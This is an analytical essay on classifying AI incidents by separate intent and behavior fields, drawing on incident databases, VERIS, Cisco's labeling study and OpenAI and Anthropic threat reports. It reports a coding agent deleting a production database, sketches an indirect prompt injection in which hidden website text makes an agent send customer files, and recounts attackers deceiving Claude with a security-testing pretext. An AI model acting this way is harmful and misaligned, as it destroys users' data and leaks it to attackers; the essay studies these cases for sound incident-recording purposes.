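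A description at that level makes a repeat easy to recognize. In April 2026 a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire database of the rental platform PocketOS. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage. The provider, tool and victim differed from those in Lemkin's case, and neither event had an attacker, but both involved the same behavior.

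### Frauds in which the model works as designed

In March 2019, fraudsters phoned the chief executive of a British energy firm in what sounded like his boss's voice and demanded €220,000. If they used voice-cloning software, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 200* alleges, it worked as they intended, so the incident has no obvious place in a taxonomy of failures. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes from their registry.

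The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists GMF among the taxonomies applied to this fraud and to the $35 million voice-cloning fraud in its *Incident 147*. An annotator might justify a label such as "unsafe exposure or access" by arguing that the software should not have been available to criminals. But that is a judgment about what the provider should have prevented, which no recording of the call could confirm.

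A better reply is to describe the behavior without calling it a failure. "Produced speech in the voice of a real executive" is true whoever asked for it. Schemes based on harm don't have this problem. Hoffmann and Frase state that AI harm doesn't require a malfunction, and one of their examples is deepfake pornography, in which users misuse a working tool. The objection therefore holds against taxonomies that admit only failures, but not against outcome-based schemes in general.

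Even the Agent Incident Registry takes some account of intent. Its curators use "safety failure" only for events without an adversary, and "misuse" is one of its eight families of trigger. Often they need to establish only whether an outsider supplied the trigger, for instance in a malicious email that anyone can read, which is easier than finding out what the sender hoped to gain. But to classify an incident as "misuse", they must judge the user's purpose.

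### A scam and a mistake under one harm label

The OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) describes scammers who imitated several executives in a pre-recorded video meeting and persuaded finance staff in Hong Kong to transfer the money. Under the OECD's definition, both the company and SaaStr suffered harm to property. A yearly total for that category would count both incidents, although police would need to deal with the first and Replit's engineers with the second.

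Such a total is still useful to an insurer setting a premium or a government budgeting for victim support, because they need to know how much people lost and can examine the reasons later. Anyone who needs to separate the two cases can add a field for behavior, since imitating an executive and deleting a database are clearly different behaviors.

That remedy fails when the behavior is also the same. The criminal and the office worker in the hypothetical break-ins would get identical entries if the same data reached an unauthorized person in both cases. The argument for recording intent is stronger here, because a ban would stop one of them but do nothing useful about the other.

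### Behavior that outsiders cannot see

Logs are good evidence only for people who have access to them. In the energy firm fraud, the AI Incident Database lists the software's developer as "Unknown". Even the fraudsters' use of AI is only alleged, and if a skilled human mimic made the call, the fraud was not an AI incident.

Agents' behavior is often just as unclear. For 390 of the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held, and no record identifies which tools the agent could use. Kumar and colleagues leave both fields out of their analysis. They also concede that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first curator's labels, so nobody has yet measured whether two people working independently would label the incidents the same way.

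Missing facts about behavior are easier to obtain than missing facts about motive because somebody often has them. Replit could find out which commands its agent ran, and a regulator could ask Replit for that information. Harm can be clear even when the system is unknown. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Voice Used in CEO Impersonation Scam* (2020), which apparently concerns the same energy firm, treats the lost money as direct financial harm, a classification that doesn't depend on whose software the callers used.

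The registry also shows how to report uncertainty about labels. It flags 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Among the records coded as agent actions, 33% involved realized harm. Reassigning the doubtful records to change that share as much as possible in each direction gave a range of 27% to 42%.

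## The case for recording intent and behavior separately

A two-axis scheme records intent and behavior separately, so an editor can enter both the criminal's motive and the agent's actions for the break-in without choosing one to decide the category.

The main argument for recording intent and behavior separately is that both facts can't be recovered from a single label such as "misuse". Anyone with both fields can always ignore one of them and count only intentional incidents, or only intrusions.

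Separate fields also make corrections easier. If the police discovered a year later that the office worker had planned the theft, an editor would change only the intent field. In an intent-based scheme, the entry would move to another category, and last year's totals would change.

### Two labels for one conversation

A clear version of the scheme comes from content moderation. In a paper from May 2026, Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe how their team at Cisco labels conversations with AI systems. For each type of harm, such as harassment, a conversation gets two yes/no labels. "Intent" means an attempt to cause or obtain harm. "Content" means that harmful material appears in the conversation. The two labels are independent, which gives four combinations:

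| Intent | Content | What it indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone probed the system and the model refused | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and doesn't get it |
| No | Yes | Harmful material arrived on an innocent request | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person |
| Yes | Yes | A guardrail failed, if the system produced or surfaced the material | The model writes the defamatory message |
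| No | No | The conversation is clean | A user asks how employers should handle harassment complaints |

Organizations differ in which combinations of intent and behavior they need to track. The operator of a public chatbot may want only to keep harmful material away from users, since asking for it may not break any rule. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant may want to log every attempt, including those the model refused, so that its security team can investigate repeat offenders. Many earlier moderation systems used one label per category, which would not let either organization separate the cases it cares about from the rest.

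Berlin and Swanda label the whole conversation because some attackers build up to a harmful request gradually. A question about bus routes to a certain street is ordinary by itself, but less so after ten messages about a former partner who has just moved there.

The scheme would need some changes to suit an incident database. "Content" is not quite the same as model behavior, because the harmful material may come from the user. If someone pastes in a threatening letter and asks the model to improve it, both labels could be positive even though the model refused. An incident record would therefore have to show who produced the material. It would also need a field for harm outside the conversation, since a transcript doesn't show whether anyone sent the letter.

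An incident record also needs "unknown" as a third value for intent, alongside "yes" and "no". Cisco's labeling models must answer yes or no on each axis, with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and their instructions for harassment are to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguous. A "no" for intent can therefore mean either that the user was innocent or that the intent was unclear. That may be reasonable for a filter that has to block a message or let it through, but someone compiling a record can wait before deciding. Doubt about intent is common enough to matter. Berlin and Swanda found that three human annotators with the same detailed rules disagreed about intent in 30% of benchmark conversations when the category was nonviolent crime.

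### Prompt injection and the question of whose intent

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the office worker again asks for a summary of her company's suppliers. One supplier's website contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI agent to send its user's customer files to a certain address. The agent reads the instruction and sends the files.

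No single label describes this incident well. If an editor classifies it as intentional, readers may assume that the office worker was the culprit. If the editor classifies it as unintentional because the worker meant no harm, the record omits the attacker. A behavioral label such as "disclosed confidential data" is accurate, but it would also apply to an agent that attached the wrong file by mistake. The two cases need different remedies, because a software company can fix the careless agent by itself, while the hidden text also requires a warning to other companies whose agents might visit the page.

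Cisco's two labels only partly solve the problem. Its rules describe intent as what the user is trying to do, so the event would probably count as content without intent, just like the innocent forum summary. An intent field has to specify whose intent it describes. A fuller entry would record that the user had no harmful intent, that the outsider did, and that the model sent customer files to an unauthorized address.

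When agents work with each other, it also becomes unclear who the "user" is. Berlin and Swanda point out that one model's output becomes another's input, and that the roles of attacker and victim can change from turn to turn. An agent that has taken in a hidden instruction may pass it on to a second agent, whose only "user" is the first.

### Use within purpose, or misuse

The coding scheme in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) does record whose conduct was at issue. The paper studied whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. It used language models to code 9,001 incidents from three public repositories (the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC) according to written rules.

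In one step, the coder records what the provider says the system is for, then labels the use that led to harm "within purpose", "misuse" or "unclear". For misuse, the coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. Other fields cover the type of harm, the type of risk and how much human review took place between the system's act and the harm. Every label is void unless a word-for-word quotation from the incident record or a linked article supports it.

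The coder judges how someone used the system, not whether it worked. A swindler's voice clone is therefore coded as misuse even if it is flawless, and a self-driving car that hits a cyclist on an ordinary trip is coded as within purpose. The coder chooses "unclear" only when the sources don't show how anyone used the system.

The codebook's rules bar coders from deciding whether the misuse was "reasonably foreseeable" to the provider, a term from the EU's AI Act, because that is "a legal question". This keeps judgments about the provider's fault out of a field about someone else's conduct.

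A field that records whether someone used a system within its provider's purpose doesn't record intent. A driver who falls asleep with driver assistance switched on is using it outside its purpose, so the coder would mark misuse, although the driver meant no harm. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate with a nudify app is using the app as its developer intended, so the coder would mark "within purpose", although both the user and the developer meant harm. The field is useful, but a two-axis record needs a separate entry for what the person wanted.

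The choice of party can also be difficult. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses they supplied. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Under the codebook, Meta is the deployer and the hackers would presumably be third parties, because that category covers attackers who act "on or through the system". But the hackers typed their requests into the chatbot like anyone else, so "user" would also be defensible.

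The risk type field also depends on intent. An incident belongs under "malicious actors and misuse" if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and elsewhere if the system went wrong by itself. For fabricated political media, the coder chooses disinformation when a campaign, state or named group was behind it, and false information when a single fake spread and nobody identified its maker. The same video would change category if a journalist later traced it to one of these groups. With separate fields, the entry "fabricated video of a candidate" would stay the same and only "maker unknown" would change.

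Allmendinger and colleagues don't report how many incidents were within purpose and how many were misuse, although their released dataset includes this label for each one. The closest figure they give is that 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%) fall under malicious actors and misuse. That figure is a poor substitute because it comes from the risk-type field and would leave out cases like the sleeping driver.

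### Actors and motives in cybersecurity records

Cybersecurity investigators have recorded these facts separately for much longer. The telecommunications company Verizon developed the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) in 2010, according to its *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe*. The company needed a common format for breach records from many contributors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* lists the four axes of VERIS: whose actions affected the assets, what the actions were, which assets they affected, and how.

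VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) treats motive as an attribute of the actor. The options include espionage, financial gain, ideology, a grudge, convenience, and "fun, curiosity, or pride", which would suit the student in the break-in example. An investigator can choose more than one, and can give different motives to insiders and outsiders in the same incident. If a gang bribes an employee who already resents the company, the investigator can record financial gain for the gang and a grudge for the employee.

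The list also separates "not applicable (unintentional action)" from "unknown". The first means an investigator has concluded that nobody intended the harm, and the second means the question is still open. Many AI incident records would benefit from the same distinction.

Recording actor type and motive in separate fields can correct the assumption that one reveals the other. In Verizon's 2025 data, as ASIS International reported, espionage was a motive for 74% of state-sponsored actors and financial gain was a motive for 28%. (The figures overlap because an actor can have several motives.) An analyst who assumed that state-sponsored actors were only interested in espionage would have missed the financial motive.

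VERIS's *Threat Actions* uses "misuse" more narrowly, only for cases where people an organization trusts, such as employees, use their access in a way it didn't intend, with or without malice. An employee who pastes confidential source code into an unapproved chatbot commits misuse in this sense, even if only for convenience, but a stranger who clones a voice for a fraud does not. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) ranks such use of unauthorized AI services third among the non-malicious insider actions that data-loss monitoring detected in 2025. Comparing totals for "misuse" across schemes therefore requires checking the definitions first.

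VERIS also has gaps in how it covers AI. When the agent breaks into a supplier's network on its own, it is hard to say who the actor is, because the 2014 list of external actors contains only people and organizations, apart from "force majeure" (nature and chance). The provider's negligence would also be hard to record. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) excludes anyone who only contributed through an error, such as an employee whose faulty settings let an attacker in. By the same logic, a provider with flimsy safeguards would not appear as an actor in the criminal's break-in.

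### Banned accounts sorted by technique

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, combines the intent-based and outcome-based approaches. It summarizes what each account holder did and matches the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. For example, 560 account holders used Claude to develop malware, while 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a compromised network.

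The data cover only accounts that Anthropic banned after judging their users to be malicious. The coding therefore shows what those users did with Claude, but not how often innocent people, such as hired testers, do the same things. A full two-axis study would code the techniques of both groups.

Among the banned actors, facts about the person were a weak guide to what the model did, which is a reason to record both. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

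A list of techniques also leaves out how the attacker used them. The espionage group that posed as a security firm used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors, yet it received the highest possible risk score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group having Claude Code chain the steps together and carry them out with little human involvement. ATT&CK had no entry for that, so there would be no way to record it in a behavior field limited to ATT&CK techniques.

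Guru and colleagues' risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, but Guru and colleagues add them so that a case can still score above zero when one factor is absent or unclear. Their example is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. If, for illustration, each factor ran from 0 to 10 and the beginner scored 0 for the actor, 9 for the model's contribution and 6 for potential impact, multiplying would give 0 and adding would give 15.

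Adding the scores solves that problem but brings back the weakness of a single label. A criminal who wrote malware that hasn't yet reached a victim might score 8, 7 and 0, which also adds up to 15. The company would want to ban the criminal but fix whatever allowed the beginner's accident, so its investigators need the three separate scores as well as the total.

### More fields, more blanks

Recording each party's intent and the model's behavior separately produces a large number of categories. Four parties (provider, deployer, user and outside attacker) could each have intended harm, not intended it, or left no evidence either way, which makes 81 combinations. Three values for the model's behavior (harmful, harmless, unknown) raise the number to 243. If the 1,200 or so entries in the AI Incident Database were spread evenly, each combination would have about five. Real entries would cluster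 in a few combinations and leave most of the others empty.

Many fields would also be blank or unknown, like most safeguard entries in the Agent Incident Registry. An editor with two news articles will seldom know much about motive. Even Verizon, which collects data from almost a hundred contributors, admits that it often lacks specific details of an incident. VERIS users share software that includes a script for making incomplete records valid by adding "unknown" values. A reader of such a record may not know whether an investigator looked for a motive and found none, or never looked.

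Even with separate fields, a report still has to choose one axis for its headline breakdown. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 62% of breaches involved a human element, 48% involved ransomware and 48% involved a third party. These categories overlap, so their percentages can't be added to make a total. For its main breakdown, Verizon sorts breaches into named patterns, such as "system intrusion" (61%) and "miscellaneous errors" (8%). The names are easy to remember, but "errors" describes a lack of intent and "intrusion" describes an action, so the breakdown partly recombines what VERIS records separately.

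A figure from a single field can also mislead. Verizon reports the motives behind healthcare breaches as 99% financial and 2% espionage. Yet miscellaneous errors are among the three most common breach patterns in healthcare, and a nurse who emails a file to the wrong patient has no motive to record. The 99% presumably covers only breaches with a known motive, and a hospital manager who read it as a share of all breaches would badly underestimate how many come from staff mistakes.

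## Whether intent can be established from the available evidence

Verizon can report a motive for a breach only if somebody has established one, and the same limitation applies to every intent field. If investigators can seldom find out what a user wanted, the case for classifying incidents by intent is weaker. Their evidence ranges from a single typed sentence to a criminal verdict, and few record keepers have all of it. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

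| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the conversation | What the user asked for, and any reason given | The reason may be false, or the user may be joking or writing fiction | The provider; sometimes the deployer; police with a legal order |
| Patterns across an account | Whether weeks of activity fit the stated reason | One person may use several accounts or several companies' models | The provider |
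| Payment and network traces | Who paid, and where the user connected from | Stolen keys and VPNs point to the wrong person or place | The provider; payment companies; police with a legal order |
| Outside intelligence | Whether the activity matches a known group, or whether a claimed client exists | Analysts may match the wrong group, and others often can't check their sources | Security companies, victims, governments |
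| Court findings | A defined state of mind, after both sides have argued | Verdicts are rare and come late | Usually anyone |

Payment and network traces fit this order least well. They are hard to dispute, but they mainly identify who sent a request, which doesn't establish that person's intent.

### The words of a conversation

Sometimes a user's intent is clear from their own words, as when someone asks for a defamatory message about a coworker. Other requests are ambiguous, and one way to measure the ambiguity is to have several people read the same conversations and see whether they agree on the intent.

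Berlin and Swanda at Cisco studied how often people and AI models disagree about intent, using 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. Four people labeled all the conversations, as did three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1). The people and the models used the same definitions, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often the three models failed to reach a unanimous verdict on intent, and did the same for a fixed group of three of the people.

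| Category | Splits on intent per 1,000 conversations: three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The annotators split on 30.1% of the 392 conversations, or 118, but most of these splits may reflect disagreement about what counts as a crime rather than difficulty reading intent. Berlin and Swanda describe about 100 similar requests about copyright, such as how to download a film for free. The intent behind these requests is clear, and the definition covers piracy, but three of the four annotators didn't flag them, apparently because they didn't think of piracy as a real crime. Depending on which annotator was left out of the trio, such requests could account for most of the 118 splits.

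The figures also can't show that intent is harder to label than content, because Berlin and Swanda published no matching human figures for content. They did publish intent and content figures for AI models, using WildChat, a different collection made up of real ChatGPT conversations. For each category they sampled 1,200 conversations and weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful ones are in practice. The next table shows how often two of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 when all three used the long definitions.

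| Category | Model compared with Opus 4.6 | Disagreements on intent per 1,000 | Disagreements on content per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | Gemini 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Harassment | Gemini 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Hate speech | Gemini 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Berlin and Swanda tested six models, which makes 15 pairs. For hate speech, all 15 pairs disagreed more often about content than about intent. For harassment, 12 did. For nonviolent crime, seven pairs disagreed more about content, seven more about intent, and one equally about both. Many of these differences are smaller than their margins of error, and people might do worse than models at judging intent. Still, the study doesn't support the common assumption that intent is harder to label than content.

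Content can be harder to judge than intent. In one conversation, a user quoted a slur from a song lyric and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. The question seems innocent, but GPT-5.4 labeled the slur harmful content and Opus 4.6 did not.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the raters were right. In the hypothetical break-in, the criminal and the hired tester typed the same sentence, so three careful reviewers would all give both users the same label and be wrong about one of them. HarmBench cannot reveal this kind of error because researchers wrote its requests as tests, so there is no real user whose purpose anyone could check. The models may also make the same mistakes, which is why Berlin and Swanda chose models from different companies.

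A label depends on how the category is defined as well as on the evidence. Labels based on the first version of Cisco's harassment definition missed 65% of the HarmBench cases that people considered harassment, many of them requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. A revised definition reduced the share missed to 48% for the same requests.

Better rules do not remove all the doubt. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat across both labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements by hand and judged most of them genuinely ambiguous. A person could settle them only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Cisco's definitions are meant to set that starting point by stating how cautious raters should be about flagging, but the models applied "high" and "moderate" caution differently. Two editors of an incident database could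 likewise read the same transcript, follow the same rules and record different intents.

### Patterns across an account

A longer record of a user's activity makes intent easier to establish, because a false explanation has to fit everything the user does. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) applies this point to violence, noting that a message may seem harmless by itself but belong to a pattern across several conversations that suggests something worse. The company's reviewers therefore look at the surrounding conversation and at behavior over time. Anthropic likewise used both automated safeguards and investigations to find the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity.

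Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that an espionage group posed as a security firm and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Each task looked legitimate by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt the group's story.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because it was sustained. The company then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended, and banned accounts as it identified them. The group had broken into a handful of its targets.

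Two other facts in Anthropic's account are hard to reconcile with the pretext of security testing. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and a genuine tester would need permission from every one of them. The operators also had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value. A tester has to show that data is exposed but has no obvious reason to rank it this way.

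All of this is evidence of behavior. Anthropic could reject the operators' story without a confession because it had enough of their activity to compare with it. Investigators often infer an intent label from a record of behavior, so a careful record also lets others check the label.

Evidence of this kind takes time to accumulate, and the group had already got into some networks before the pattern became clear. It also covers only what one company can see. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, and OpenAI has found that attackers often use several platforms.

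### Traces, intelligence and verdicts

Payment and network records can connect an account to a real person, or to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen key. In the ShinyHunters case, according to Anthropic, attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. But attackers also make mistakes, and one French-speaking member of the same operation exposed the network address of a server used to prepare attacks.

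Police can get such records from a provider through a legal order, and they ask for them more often than for conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. In the previous six months, the figures were 224, 75 and 10. For that earlier period, OpenAI reported disclosing data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. An officer with only non-content data may know whose account it was without knowing what the person asked.

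Outside intelligence can supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic linked the Russian group GTG-20006 to state espionage partly because an operator's methods and choice of targets were "consistent with" it, which leaves room for error. Anthropic also says that investigators can no longer reliably infer from a sophisticated attack that a well-funded organization was behind it, because a hacktivist, individual criminals and a state operator each ran campaigns against many victims with AI's help.

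A broad judgment of intent needs less of this evidence than a precise one. The French-speaking operator had registered a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes the address was branding for the operator's shop, which sold stolen payment card records, though it could have been bait for victims. An editor can record criminal intent without settling that question. A provider's logs are often not enough to determine whether the motive was espionage or profit, or to identify who gave the orders.

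Criminal courts offer the strongest evidence of intent, because they can compel testimony, hear the defense and apply a defined mental state such as purpose or recklessness. But they try only people who have been identified and charged, which excludes most of the foreign operators in the threat reports, and a verdict may come years after the event. Editors of public databases can cite a verdict once there is one. Until then, they usually rely on what a company, a victim or the police choose to say, so they often record someone else's conclusion about intent without the evidence for it.

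### Honest users who look suspicious

Companies can also mistake an honest user for an attacker. The risk is high because honest users far outnumber attackers. Cisco estimated that harassment occurs in about 0.88% of the conversations it handles. Suppose a reviewer judged 99% of both the harassing and the innocent conversations correctly. Of 100,000 conversations, 880 would involve harassment, and the reviewer would catch 871 of them. The reviewer would also wrongly flag 991 of the 99,120 innocent ones. More than half of the flagged conversations would be innocent, even with accuracy that probably no real reviewer could achieve.

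This error is most likely to affect people whose work resembles an attack. A hired security tester asks for the same intrusion techniques as a criminal, and a vaccine researcher may need to know what makes a virus spread. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic's latest models have stronger safeguards to restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons. Such safeguards can stop a weapon maker who lies about why they are asking, but they also deny honest biologists some help.

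OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may pick up warning signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and trained staff review what those systems flag. Banned users can appeal, and the share of appeals that succeed would give at least a rough idea of how often the company bans the wrong people. But OpenAI has not committed to publishing even the number of bans in its planned safety reports, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). A record of incidents based on banned accounts will therefore count some honest users as malicious, and nobody outside the company can tell how many.

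A provider can settle part of the question in advance with an identity-checked access program. Applicants prove who they are and explain their work, and approved users face fewer restrictions. In the break-in case, the tester could show her contract before she started, while the criminal would have to forge one or give up.

The check establishes identity and perhaps permission, but not what someone will do later. The student in the same example had permission to test one machine, so he could pass the check and then exceed that permission. The extortionist Anthropic described, who claimed to have earned legitimate rewards from companies they also robbed, might have looked like a good applicant. Thieves can also steal an approved user's login, and a skilled amateur without an employer may find it hard to prove an honest purpose. An incident record should list verified access separately from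 intent, so that readers don't take approval as proof of innocence.

### When companies alert the police

Threats of violence force companies to judge intent before anyone has acted. In the best-known case, Canadian police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

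CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that the account's conversations had raised concerns about possible violent intentions. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers banned the account but did not refer it because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

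O'Leary added that OpenAI had since changed its criteria with help from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. The earlier criteria could miss someone who never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company can now identify a risk even if a user doesn't mention these, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

The company later drew a different conclusion from the same June 2025 conversations, much as Cisco's labels changed when it rewrote its definition of harassment. The new conclusion is easier to reach now that everyone knows what the account's owner went on to do. A fair test of the criteria would also count the users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

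The reviewers also lacked part of the record. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. The letter doesn't say what the second account contained, so it is unclear whether seeing that account would have changed the reviewers' decision.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the community, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported. Under the policy OpenAI published that month, trained staff review automated flags in context, and serious cases go to a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

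Companies decide whether to refer a user to the police by predicting danger. They can reasonably report someone who is probably just angry if the possible harm is bad enough, just as people evacuate a building after a bomb threat that is likely a hoax. An incident database should therefore not count a referral as established intent. It could record "referred to police" separately, which would be accurate whatever the user meant.

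Outsiders have had little chance to judge whether OpenAI's reviewers read the account correctly. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Every claim in the lawsuit is untested (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Some of the conversations became public only because an American journalist revealed them (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

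Even a regulator with legal powers may have to wait for evidence. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company challenged the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, includes the company's conclusion about the attacker's intent but not what the attacker wrote.

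A Brazilian case shows the opposite risk. A 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months, and police believe he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack other people. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Police, who thought he meant to act by June 20, arrested him on June 19, 2026.

InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's reporting, describes a Brazilian man who was arrested after telling ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son. A search of his home turned up four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. A police official said that everything the platform had reported was confirmed. But investigators thought the rope might mean that he intended to kill himself, and they were still waiting for tests on the substances.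 His lawyer maintains that he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. After 54 days in custody, he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. As of September, prosecutors had not charged him.

Police could check one claim in the messages. The farmer wrote that he had offered another man money to kill him and his son, and that the man had refused. If this happened, the man witnessed an act outside the conversation, and his testimony would be much stronger evidence than anything the farmer told ChatGPT about his feelings.

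According to Rijo, the lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they could show whether a violent sentence was part of a story the user and the model were writing together or an answer to a sincere question about how he was feeling. Experts interviewed by Diniz (2026) in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* questioned how far such messages can serve as evidence and stressed the need for the full context.

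An editor recording this case today should list the farmer's intent as alleged and disputed. Nobody has reported an attack, so his conversations would be at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions. But if he meant none of it, his 54 days in custody are a harm, and OpenAI's threat-detection system contributed to it.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites news reports about the Brazilian arrest and a cyberstalking case in Florida. But Rijo notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many conversations it had screened. Without such figures, we can't tell from the total how often OpenAI judges intent correctly. The company plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't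 promised to include these figures.

OpenAI has decided not to rely on intent at all for some questions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes new limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, which apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when a question appears harmless. Users can't get around these limits by lying about their purpose, but a historian studying school shootings will get the same shortened answer as someone hoping to imitate one.

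## How unknown intent distorts the counts

When an editor can't establish intent, the choice between entering a value and leaving the field blank changes the totals. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents. Its editors have established that 40 were intentional and 35 were not, but they don't know about the other 25. An analyst then asks what share of the incidents were intentional.

| What the analyst does with the 25 unknowns | Calculation | Intentional share |
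|---|---|---|
| Counts them as accidents | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 40 / 75 | 53% |
| Counts them as intentional | 65 / 100 | 65% |
| Assumes nothing | 40 / 100 to 65 / 100 | 40% to 65% |

One newspaper could report that most incidents are intentional and another that most are not, and neither would have misread a single record.

Counting the unknowns as accidents is a default rule, which fixes the value that coders enter when they lack evidence. This rule amounts to a claim that all 25 incidents were accidents, even though it seems cautious because it accuses nobody. Leaving the unknowns out also implies something about them, because it assumes that they have the same mix as the known incidents and that about 13 of the 25 were therefore intentional. That assumption would be reasonable if the facts had gone missing by chance, for example because a server lost a quarter of the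 files. It is less reasonable if intentional incidents are harder to resolve than accidents.

The last row gives the lowest and highest shares consistent with the records. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of unknowns, here 25 percentage points. If the 75 known labels are right, the true share lies between the bounds. New evidence about the unknowns narrows the range. For example, if investigators resolved ten of them and found that six were intentional, the range would be 46% to 61%.

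### How much uncertainty coders record

The number of unknowns depends heavily on who codes the incidents. For the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* taxonomy, two annotators from Hoffmann's center at Georgetown independently classified each incident. They recorded 72 accidents, four incidents that were "deliberate or expected", and 24 that were unclear, so the intentional share could be from 4% to 28%. In the automated MIT labels for the same database, 416 of 988 incidents are intentional and only 12 are "other", the value for unclear or mixed intent. That puts the intentional share between 42% and 43%.

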